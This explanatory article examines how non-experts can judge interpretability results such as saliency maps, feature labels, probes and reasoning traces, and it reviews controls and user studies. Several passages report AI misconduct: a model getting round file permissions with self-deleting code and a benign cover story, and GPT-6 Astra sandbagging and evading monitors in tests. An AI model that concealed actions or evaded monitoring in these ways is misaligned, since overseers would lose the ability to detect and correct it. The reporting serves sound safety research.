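# How non-experts judge interpretability results they cannot check

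## What is an interpretability result, and what does it take to judge one from outside?

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model produces its output. An interpretability result is a statement, map, label or text meant to show how a model works inside or why it gave a particular output. Specialists with access to the model can test such a result, but most of the people who have to decide whether to believe it (users, doctors, lawyers, officials, journalists, voters) cannot. A non-expert here is anyone who lacks the skill or the access to examine the model, which usually includes senior cardiologists and appeal judges.

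In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had searched the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers attach a meaning to, and had linked some to deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. For instance, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored.

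TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reported the findings to general readers. In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it got around the restriction by inserting code into a configuration file and set the code to delete itself afterwards. The model gave a harmless reason, that this kept the record of file changes clean, but Anthropic's tools detected signals of concealment. Readers of the article cannot check either account.

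A "deception" feature can be active when no one is deceiving anyone. According to the system card, Anthropic's pipeline flagged a training transcript when a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. It then discarded groups of transcripts in which the feature had responded only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A "deception" feature can also stay inactive during a lie. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features automatically labeled "deception" were seldom active while models lied to win a game.

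### Internal activity and the forms in which people see it

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that list in steps, also using the lists at earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token is called an activation, and all the activations together are the model's internal activity. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and runs again to get the next. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in roughly these terms for a tool aimed at people with no background in machine learning.

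These numbers come from training and are not written by developers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process and the model's abilities emerge from it, usually without anyone understanding the mechanism. A person who opened the model would find only numbers, so access alone does little to explain how it works. Non-experts encounter attempts to make these numbers readable in four main forms.

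An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output. For a photograph, the map is usually a coloured overlay, also called a saliency map. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An accurate map for such a model would highlight the fingers.

Labelled features mostly come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the activation as h and the strengths of the features as z. The network rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises

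‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

in which the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Meaning appears nowhere in the formula. A person or another model adds the label afterwards, often by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active, and the label is a guess that can miss. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for searching features, includes the case of a user interested in superheroes who found a promising feature. It turned out to respond to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

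A third form is the readout of an intermediate layer. The widely used logit lens applies the model's final step to a middle layer's activation and lists the tokens it comes closest to. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt was about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" gave "France" first and "Paris" third. Newer readouts produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward a faithful description. Anthropic used a similar tool on Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the texts may contain invented details. It treated a concept as solidly supported when the texts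 mentioned it consistently, especially across several tokens.

Chatbot users most often see the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. When Anthropic's testers told Claude Mythos Preview to take a certain action 1% of the time, it typically wrote that 1% is very low, so the likely outcome was "no", and that it would go with "no". In the TIME article *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth (2026) compared the trace to a maths student's scrap paper, which is useful but is not the thinking itself. Some products show only a machine-written summary of the trace, which can introduce further differences from the model's computation.

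### A convincing account, a true account and a correct answer

Faithfulness is how closely an interpretability result matches the model's actual computation. Plausibility is how convincing the result seems to a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and notes that a result can have either without the other. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of how the model reached it. If the account is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons the model never used, and the paper suggests that this may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the interpretation is faithful or the model's prediction was correct.

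Whether the AI's answer is right is a separate question from whether the account of how the AI reached it is right. The model that relies on fingers can illustrate every combination (the photographs are invented).

| | The account is faithful | The account is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | An angler holds a fish. The model outputs "fish" and relied on the fingers. The map colours the fingers. | An angler holds a fish. The model outputs "fish" and relied on the fingers. The map colours the fish. |
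| **The answer is wrong** | A hand holds a shoe. The model outputs "fish" and relied on the fingers. The map colours the fingers. | A hand holds a shoe. The model outputs "fish" and relied on the fingers. The map colours the shoe. |

The top row is hard to judge by eye because the false map, which colours the fish, looks right, and the true map, which colours the fingers, looks like a malfunction. Checking the answer does not help, because it is correct in both cells.

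The Mythos Preview material has the same gap. In one training episode, the model had to delete files but lacked the tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic counted this as a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the plan. Anyone can confirm that emptying the files accomplished the task, but that doesn't show whether the label fits the feature.

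### What an insider can test

A specialist with access to a model can intervene on it. One way is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues explain with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again with a single activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation contains enough information to change the answer. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere.

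Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about features. A handful of selected texts on which a feature is active is weak support for its label. Correct predictions about new texts, including texts on which the feature should stay inactive, are moderate support. Near-misses and counterexamples that separate the feature from similar ones are stronger support. A claim that the feature plays a part in the model's behaviour requires interventions with controls, and even a successful intervention does not prove that the model normally works that way.

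An intervention can also have the opposite effect to the one a feature's label suggests. Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where the model had searched for login credentials. The model largely stopped searching, often because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused, although a reader of the label would probably expect more of the bad behaviour. The researchers interpret this to mean that the feature carries a negative connotation along with its content, and that at high strength this connotation triggers refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase the unwanted action.

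Specialists have no definitive test for interpretability results either. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness with indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

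### Signs, confidence and reliance

Someone who cannot run any of these tests has to go by signs: how clear the picture is, who published it, whether other groups agree. The likelihood ratio measures what a sign is worth. It is how much more often the sign appears with true results than with false ones. Suppose a sign accompanies 80% of true results and 20% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, and the rule for updating is

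odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A person who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. A person who starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, about 31%. A sign that appears equally often with true and false results has a ratio of 1 and should not change either person's estimate.

Plausibility is the most readily available sign that a result is true. The ratio of how often true results seem plausible to how often false ones do depends on how the results were produced. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models favour plausibility over faithfulness when they explain themselves, because of how developers train them. To the extent that this is true, false explanations will seem plausible about as often as true ones, and the ratio will fall towards 1. Estimating this ratio requires a batch of results that someone with access to the model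 has already sorted into true and false.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who makes 100 judgements at 80% confidence is overconfident by 20 percentage points if 60 are right, and underconfident by 10 if 90 are right. Measuring calibration takes many judgements, because even a well-calibrated person will be wrong on about one in five of the judgements they make at 80% confidence.

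Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave each participant eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, along with AI answers, four right and four wrong. A participant who accepted every answer would over-rely four times, and could avoid over-reliance by rejecting every answer, but would then reject four correct ones. The study also asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale, but a rating alone cannot show over-reliance, because high trust does no harm when the system is right.

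### What researchers have tested on people

Most work on explainable AI, the wider field that builds explanations for users, involves no users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and identified 128 papers that tested their method on people, out of 18,254 on the subject, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues allow for a tenfold error, which would raise the share to 7%, but they also cite an earlier survey in which about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences involved users. Even among these 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many essentially just asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

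According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), studies that recruit non-experts typically measure performance on a task, the ability to tell when the model deserves trust, or self-reported understanding and trust. The experiment with eight problems is one such study, and it tests whether people judge the answer well. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) comes somewhat closer to testing whether they judge the explanation well. Its 200 participants from 21 countries looked at visual explanations, guessed which object each one pointed to, and rated their confidence and trust. This shows whether people can read a visual explanation, but it is harder to test whether they can tell a faithful one from an unfaithful one.

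Researchers have paid much less attention to how users read findings about model internals. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from methods that score the importance of inputs, and most of it from applications other than language models. User studies of labelled features tend to recruit specialists. The 12 participants in the *ConceptViz* study were computer science students who had already taken part in language-model research, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) sought practitioners in interpretability, AI safety and model development.

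An experiment in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) is one of the few exceptions. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support. About half then saw a chart of the personality traits the chatbot would probably show, such as empathy or sycophancy. To score each trait, the researchers took the model's internal activation at the last token of the instructions and measured how far it pointed along a direction associated with that trait. After ten minutes of chatting, people with the chart reported more trust in the chatbot than people without it (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour.

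The trust result is fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = .042) and the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment also did not test whether the chart was accurate. Karny and colleagues treated the trait scores as correct when they marked participants' predictions, although in their own checks the hallucination score tracked the intended level of the trait only weakly (R² = 0.34, against 0.73 to 0.90 for the best traits). Neither this experiment nor the PatchLens study, in which 61 non-experts learned about language models with interactive tools, tested whether people could tell true findings about a model's internals from false ones.

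## How can an interpretability result look right and be wrong?

For most trained models, nobody has a complete and correct account to check an interpretability result against. Results are easier to check on a network with random weights, because researchers know it has learned nothing. If a method indicates that such a network has learned to recognise sentiment, the result is wrong.

### Testing a method on a network that has learned nothing

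*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scan study that seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish. The paper gives a small example with the language model BERT. The researchers randomized all of BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then looked for sentiment in two ways.

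In one analysis, researchers correlated a model's activations with whether a sentence was positive or negative. They tested many combinations of a layer and a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot), and some correlations were statistically significant at p < 0.05. Chance alone would produce such results, since 1,000 correlations between unrelated quantities yield about 50 significant ones at that threshold. Researchers normally correct for the number of tests, but these researchers deliberately did not, and they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

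The other was a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. It predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set with some success. This can happen for a reason other than chance. A random network still starts from the same numbers each time a given word occurs, so "awful" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, and a probe trained on labelled sentences can learn to link that pattern to negative sentiment. The probe picks up sentiment that was already in the reviewers' words, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

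The random-network test uses such networks as a comparison:

1. Run the method on the trained model and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Replace the weights with random values, keep the architecture, run the method again and record the new score.
3. Repeat this with fresh random values until there are B random networks.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained model. If there are k of them, p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

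With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match the trained model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers applied this test to the ordinary, trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. The trained model was, however, starting to do better than the copies in the later layers. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing might have reported that BERT represents sentiment throughout. That may be true, but the probes' accuracy is poor evidence for it. Random networks show how often a sign appears when training has contributed nothing. If the sign is about as common in them as in trained models, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

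### Saliency maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran an early version of this test on image classifiers. They randomised the weights of the Inception v3 network one block at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when the whole network was random.

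Some methods gave mixed results that are easy to misjudge by eye. One of them multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which puts the image into the map. Its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed a recognisable outline of the bird after researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the output, were already scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

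Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. An edge detector run on a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, which is what a viewer expects a good explanation to highlight.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels and did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers compare this to a map of a CT scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, and so explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

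The outcome of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, and trained one network to report the shape and another to report the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the modified test. If a method produces the same map of a bird for a trained and a random network, that map is no evidence about the model. The method may still be useful on other images, though, because a photograph with only one bird in it has little else to highlight.

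### Feature labels that fit a random model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in a similar way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the originals and the copies, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

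Another language model, with 70 billion parameters, then wrote a description of each feature. To score the descriptions, the researchers gave the same model each description along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and asked it to identify the texts where the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped.

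In a further control, each occurrence of a word received new random numbers, and the scores dropped to near chance. This suggests that the high scores depend on each word always entering the network as the same numbers. As long as it does, a sparse autoencoder can produce a feature that responds to that word. A label naming the word will then describe the feature accurately, but it gives no information about what the model learned in training.

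Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models that the standard score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that a high average score for the labels is not enough to show that the features reflect learned computation. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and in the smallest Pythia models the standard scores did separate trained from random networks to some extent.

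### Four failure modes, and two explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for a result to fail:

- Estimation error: the result would have been different with other data, random seeds or settings, or the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model poorly. For example, someone might look for a concept along a single direction when the model spreads it over several.
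- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
- Mismatch between quantity and claim: the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another.

The random BERT result contains estimation error, because the correlations were not corrected for multiple tests. It also has a mismatch between measurement and claim, because it measures whether a probe can read sentiment from the activations but claims that the network computes sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests deals with the estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because neither remedy removes it.

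Its example is a tiny model that receives an input X, either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output still equals X, and concludes that the model works through A. Another switches off A and concludes that it works through B. Both accounts predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity cannot decide between them. Forcing a unit to a value that it would not otherwise have does decide the matter:

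| Situation | Model's output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the account with both units is right in every row. Without the last two rows, researchers should report that either unit is enough and that the evidence does not favour one over the other. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate accounts, because backup routes may operate only in some contexts.

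An intervention can also create the pathway it appears to reveal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited a model's activations along one direction and its answer changed as predicted. The direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output and a part that affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit transferred a signal from the first part to the second, so the answer changed through a pathway the model had not been using.

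### Three levels of causal claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts causal claims in interpretability into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is refusal, which is when a chatbot declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
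| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | That change would have caused a refusal in that run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

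Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. For example, a feature can be strongly associated with an output but have little effect on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave the model Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard association method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but they also compared prediction methods across four pairs of a model and a sparse autoencoder. In cases where removing a feature had an effect, predictions based on association got the direction of the change right only 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how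 sensitive the output is to small internal changes, were right 91% to 97% of the time.

Several kinds of evidence together can still fail to establish a stronger claim. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, in the model Qwen. Removing a few heads harmed calculations with clock times much more than other tasks. Quirke could read task information from the heads he had selected, and restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest that the leading head carries the instruction to add or subtract.

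Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which looks like success on its own, but copying activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head seems to have carried general context rather than the operation itself. Quirke ran the full version of this test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not rule out that other components carry the operation.

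### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They assigned a level to each claim's method and to its wording, and counted a gap when the wording's level was higher. For example, "is decodable from" is at the level of association, while "encodes" and "the circuit" are at the highest level.

Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap between claim and evidence. Most gaps were one level wide, typically because an intervention was described as if it had revealed the one true mechanism. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels. The average rate was highest, at 64%, in papers on circuit discovery, which look for the parts of a network that carry out a task. It was 50% in papers on where models store knowledge (only three papers), 45% in evaluation papers and 35% in applied work. Abstracts were no worse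 than the rest of the text.

The main annotator was an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight. Seven AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification from fixed instructions. Their agreement on the level of the wording was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set beforehand. In this second round, Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. The result also depends on how conventional phrases are read. If "the circuit" is just a name for the circuit the researchers found, the original rate drops to 47%. The paper is also not entirely consistent, since its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the audit placed "encodes" at the highest level.

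Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how strong a claim a reader could take from a sentence, not whether the finding was correct or what its authors meant. Several independent groups had replicated the findings of one paper used to calibrate the audit, even though its wording was inflated. The audit also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". This makes it a harsh measure of authors, but a more reasonable measure of the risk to someone who skims an abstract and doesn't know that "encodes" can loosely mean "a probe can read it".

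### Reasoning traces

Of all interpretability results, non-experts are most likely to take reasoning traces at face value, because they are already in plain language. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that experiments since 2023 have often found these traces unfaithful. It relates this to non-identifiability, meaning that many plausible stories can justify the same output after the fact.

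AI companies nevertheless use traces to watch for misconduct. For this, a trace has to be monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it can detect bad behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can misdescribe how a model did a calculation and still reveal a plan to cheat. Researchers knew that traces might not stay monitorable. Gizmodo reported that a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

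In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the new model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card described a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra can better control what appears in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

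These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do rather than how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a trace that contains nothing suspicious is now weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

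Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Researchers would then have to interpret internal activity instead of text, with the problems described above. Some explanations of how "latent thoughts" (reasoning steps that a model does not write out) lead to answers are already in doubt, because researchers found that those thoughts often did not cause the answers.

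### Results that survive the controls

Some findings hold up when compared with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on random copies. But this advantage was much smaller than the advantage over guessing, because the words themselves already carry much of the information.

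A test of geographical knowledge gave a clearer result. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activity in the model Pythia-160m. For comparison, they kept the trained embeddings (the numbers with which each token enters the model) and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the end of the model the difference from the random versions was far larger than chance would explain. The model therefore builds up some geographical information, but much of what a probe finds was already in the embeddings.

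Similar evidence exists for other kinds of result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model whose saliency maps changed a great deal when researchers randomised its weights. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Quirke's transfer method failed to move an operation between prompts, but it worked with function vectors, which are patterns of activity that carry a task from a set of examples into a new prompt. The method can therefore detect at least some transferable content when it exists.

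A well-informed observer would judge each interpretability result separately rather than dismiss them all. They would check whether the method gives a different result on a network with random weights, whether an intervention had the predicted effect while its controls did not, and whether anyone had looked for a rival explanation. A result that passes these checks deserves considerably more confidence than one that only looks convincing.

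### What a reader can see in the result itself

Readers can't see most of these failures in the result itself. An outline of a bird looks the same whether the method used the model or only traced the edges. A reader could notice the problem by comparing the map with one from a random network, but a published map usually appears alone. The problem is even harder to notice in the tiny model with two units, because a closer reading of the account that credits only A would find no error. The reader would have to know that an equally good account credits only B.

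Estimation error is also hard to see. A chart of significant correlations may not show how many the researchers tried, and one run does not show how much the results would vary in another. Misspecification is visible if the researchers report how badly their best explanation fits. For a feature, a list of the texts that activate it most strongly can help. If every text contains the same word, the feature may reflect only vocabulary. This is a weak sign, however, because trained models have many such features too.

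The easiest failure for an outsider to catch is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. If the evidence for "the model represents honesty" is a probe, a reader can tell without access to the model that the claim goes further than the method, but only if the text names the method and the reader knows what a probe can establish. A reasoning trace usually comes with no method to look up, and if it leaves out the consideration that decided the answer, the remaining steps can still read as a complete argument.

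## What do non-experts go by when they cannot check a result?

Researchers have studied several of the signs that non-experts go by in experiments that change the explanation people see but keep the AI's answers the same. Nearly all of these experiments measured trust in the model or its answers, and in most of them the researchers wrote or drew the explanations themselves. The experiments therefore show which signs influence people, but not how much influence each sign deserves. That depends on the sign's likelihood ratio (how much more often it appears with correct results than with incorrect ones), which has to come from other evidence. People may also go by who presents a result, or feel reassured that an explanation exists even if they never read it.

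### Agreement with human reasoning

People may doubt a system when its explanations make no sense to them. To test this, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from an image classifier. The researchers simulated the classifier so that 38 of the 40 labels were right for some students and 28 for others. A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw red boxes over parts of the animal that a person would use to identify it, such as the ears and snout. The rest saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur.

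The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Those who had seen the odd boxes expected more mistakes than either of the other groups, even though the classifier had been equally accurate for all three. The type of explanation accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in these predictions. The effect was weaker when the students estimated the classifier's accuracy directly, and the only significant difference Nourani and colleagues report in those estimates was between odd boxes and no boxes.

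In this experiment, strange boxes reduced students' trust in the system, but sensible boxes did not raise the estimates above those of students who saw no boxes. With only 20 students per type of explanation, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from sensible boxes.

The students had just watched the classifier label 40 animals that anyone can recognise, and the new photographs were of the same kind, so that record was better evidence than the boxes. It can be reasonable to mark down a classifier that relies on the background if it will be used on photographs taken somewhere else, where it might fail. Nourani and colleagues also point out that a strange explanation may be faithful, because a model can use a patch of grass. No model produced their boxes, so the experiment could not test whether students recognised a faithful explanation.

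What would a sensible-looking attribution map be worth as a sign of faithfulness? Let s be the probability that a model relies on parts of the image that a person would also choose. A faithful map then looks sensible with probability s. If an unfaithful map looks sensible with probability u, the likelihood ratio is s/u. The following figures are invented:

| How unfaithful maps tend to look | s | u | Likelihood ratio of a sensible-looking map | Someone at 50% should move to |
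|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like random speckle | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% |
| Like an outline of the object | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |

The second row resembles the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to work like edge detectors. With such a method, a sensible-looking map is slight evidence against faithfulness, and an odd-looking one is evidence in favour (0.30/0.05 = 6). So a map's sensible look can count for or against faithfulness, depending on how the method tends to fail, which a reader of the map usually doesn't know.

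### What the reader hopes to see, or not to see

In some fields, people have firm views on what a model should take into account. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) studied bail decisions with 47 law students, though it calls them domain experts. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the others claimed at least some familiarity. Out of 37 facts about a defendant, the students most often wanted a model to ignore race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

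The researchers built a model that did the opposite on both counts. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of the model, then asked whether the students would trust it enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Mentioned | Not mentioned | 9.1% |
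| First explanation | Mentioned | Mentioned | 10% |
| Second explanation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 70% |
| Third explanation | Not mentioned | Mentioned | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as students who saw its actual rules. That multiple is imprecise because each group had only about ten people. Only one student (9.1%) who saw the actual rules trusted the model, and one more would have halved the multiple. The gap between 10% and 70% is harder to dismiss.

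Most of the effect came from leaving out race and gender. Mentioning jail terms and missed court dates did not make up for also mentioning race, and the rise from 70% to 88% amounts to about two students. The students' written reasons were also mostly about race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but the students evidently still concluded that the model ignored race.

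Each explanation gave the same decision as the model in more than 97% of test cases. An explanation can do this without mentioning race if it uses facts that correlate with race, such as a postcode. In a follow-up, only one of six more students trusted the model when they could explore it through different explanations, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races.

When a developer chooses which explanation to publish, leaving out race is a poor sign that the explanation is faithful. If half of all bail models ignore race, half of the faithful explanations will leave it out, while an unfaithful explanation chosen to win approval will always leave it out. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the omission should lower a reader's confidence in the explanation. A mention of race is much stronger evidence of faithfulness, because a developer has little reason to invent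 it. The students who rejected the model after reading about race therefore had good evidence that the explanation was faithful.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the researcher gave the empty reason that they had to make copies.

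Explanations of this kind are called placebic. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested them in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT, split into three groups of ten, planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The third group read how the app would use the details to calculate her calorie needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

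Participants rated their agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" on a five-point scale. The median rating was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that the explanations made the algorithm's workings more understandable, as did nine of the ten who saw real ones.

The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other two groups. This suggests that even an empty explanation might make people accept an answer, but the placebic text was not completely empty. It included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and several participants mentioned wanting that result or knowing that the app had promised it. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were small.

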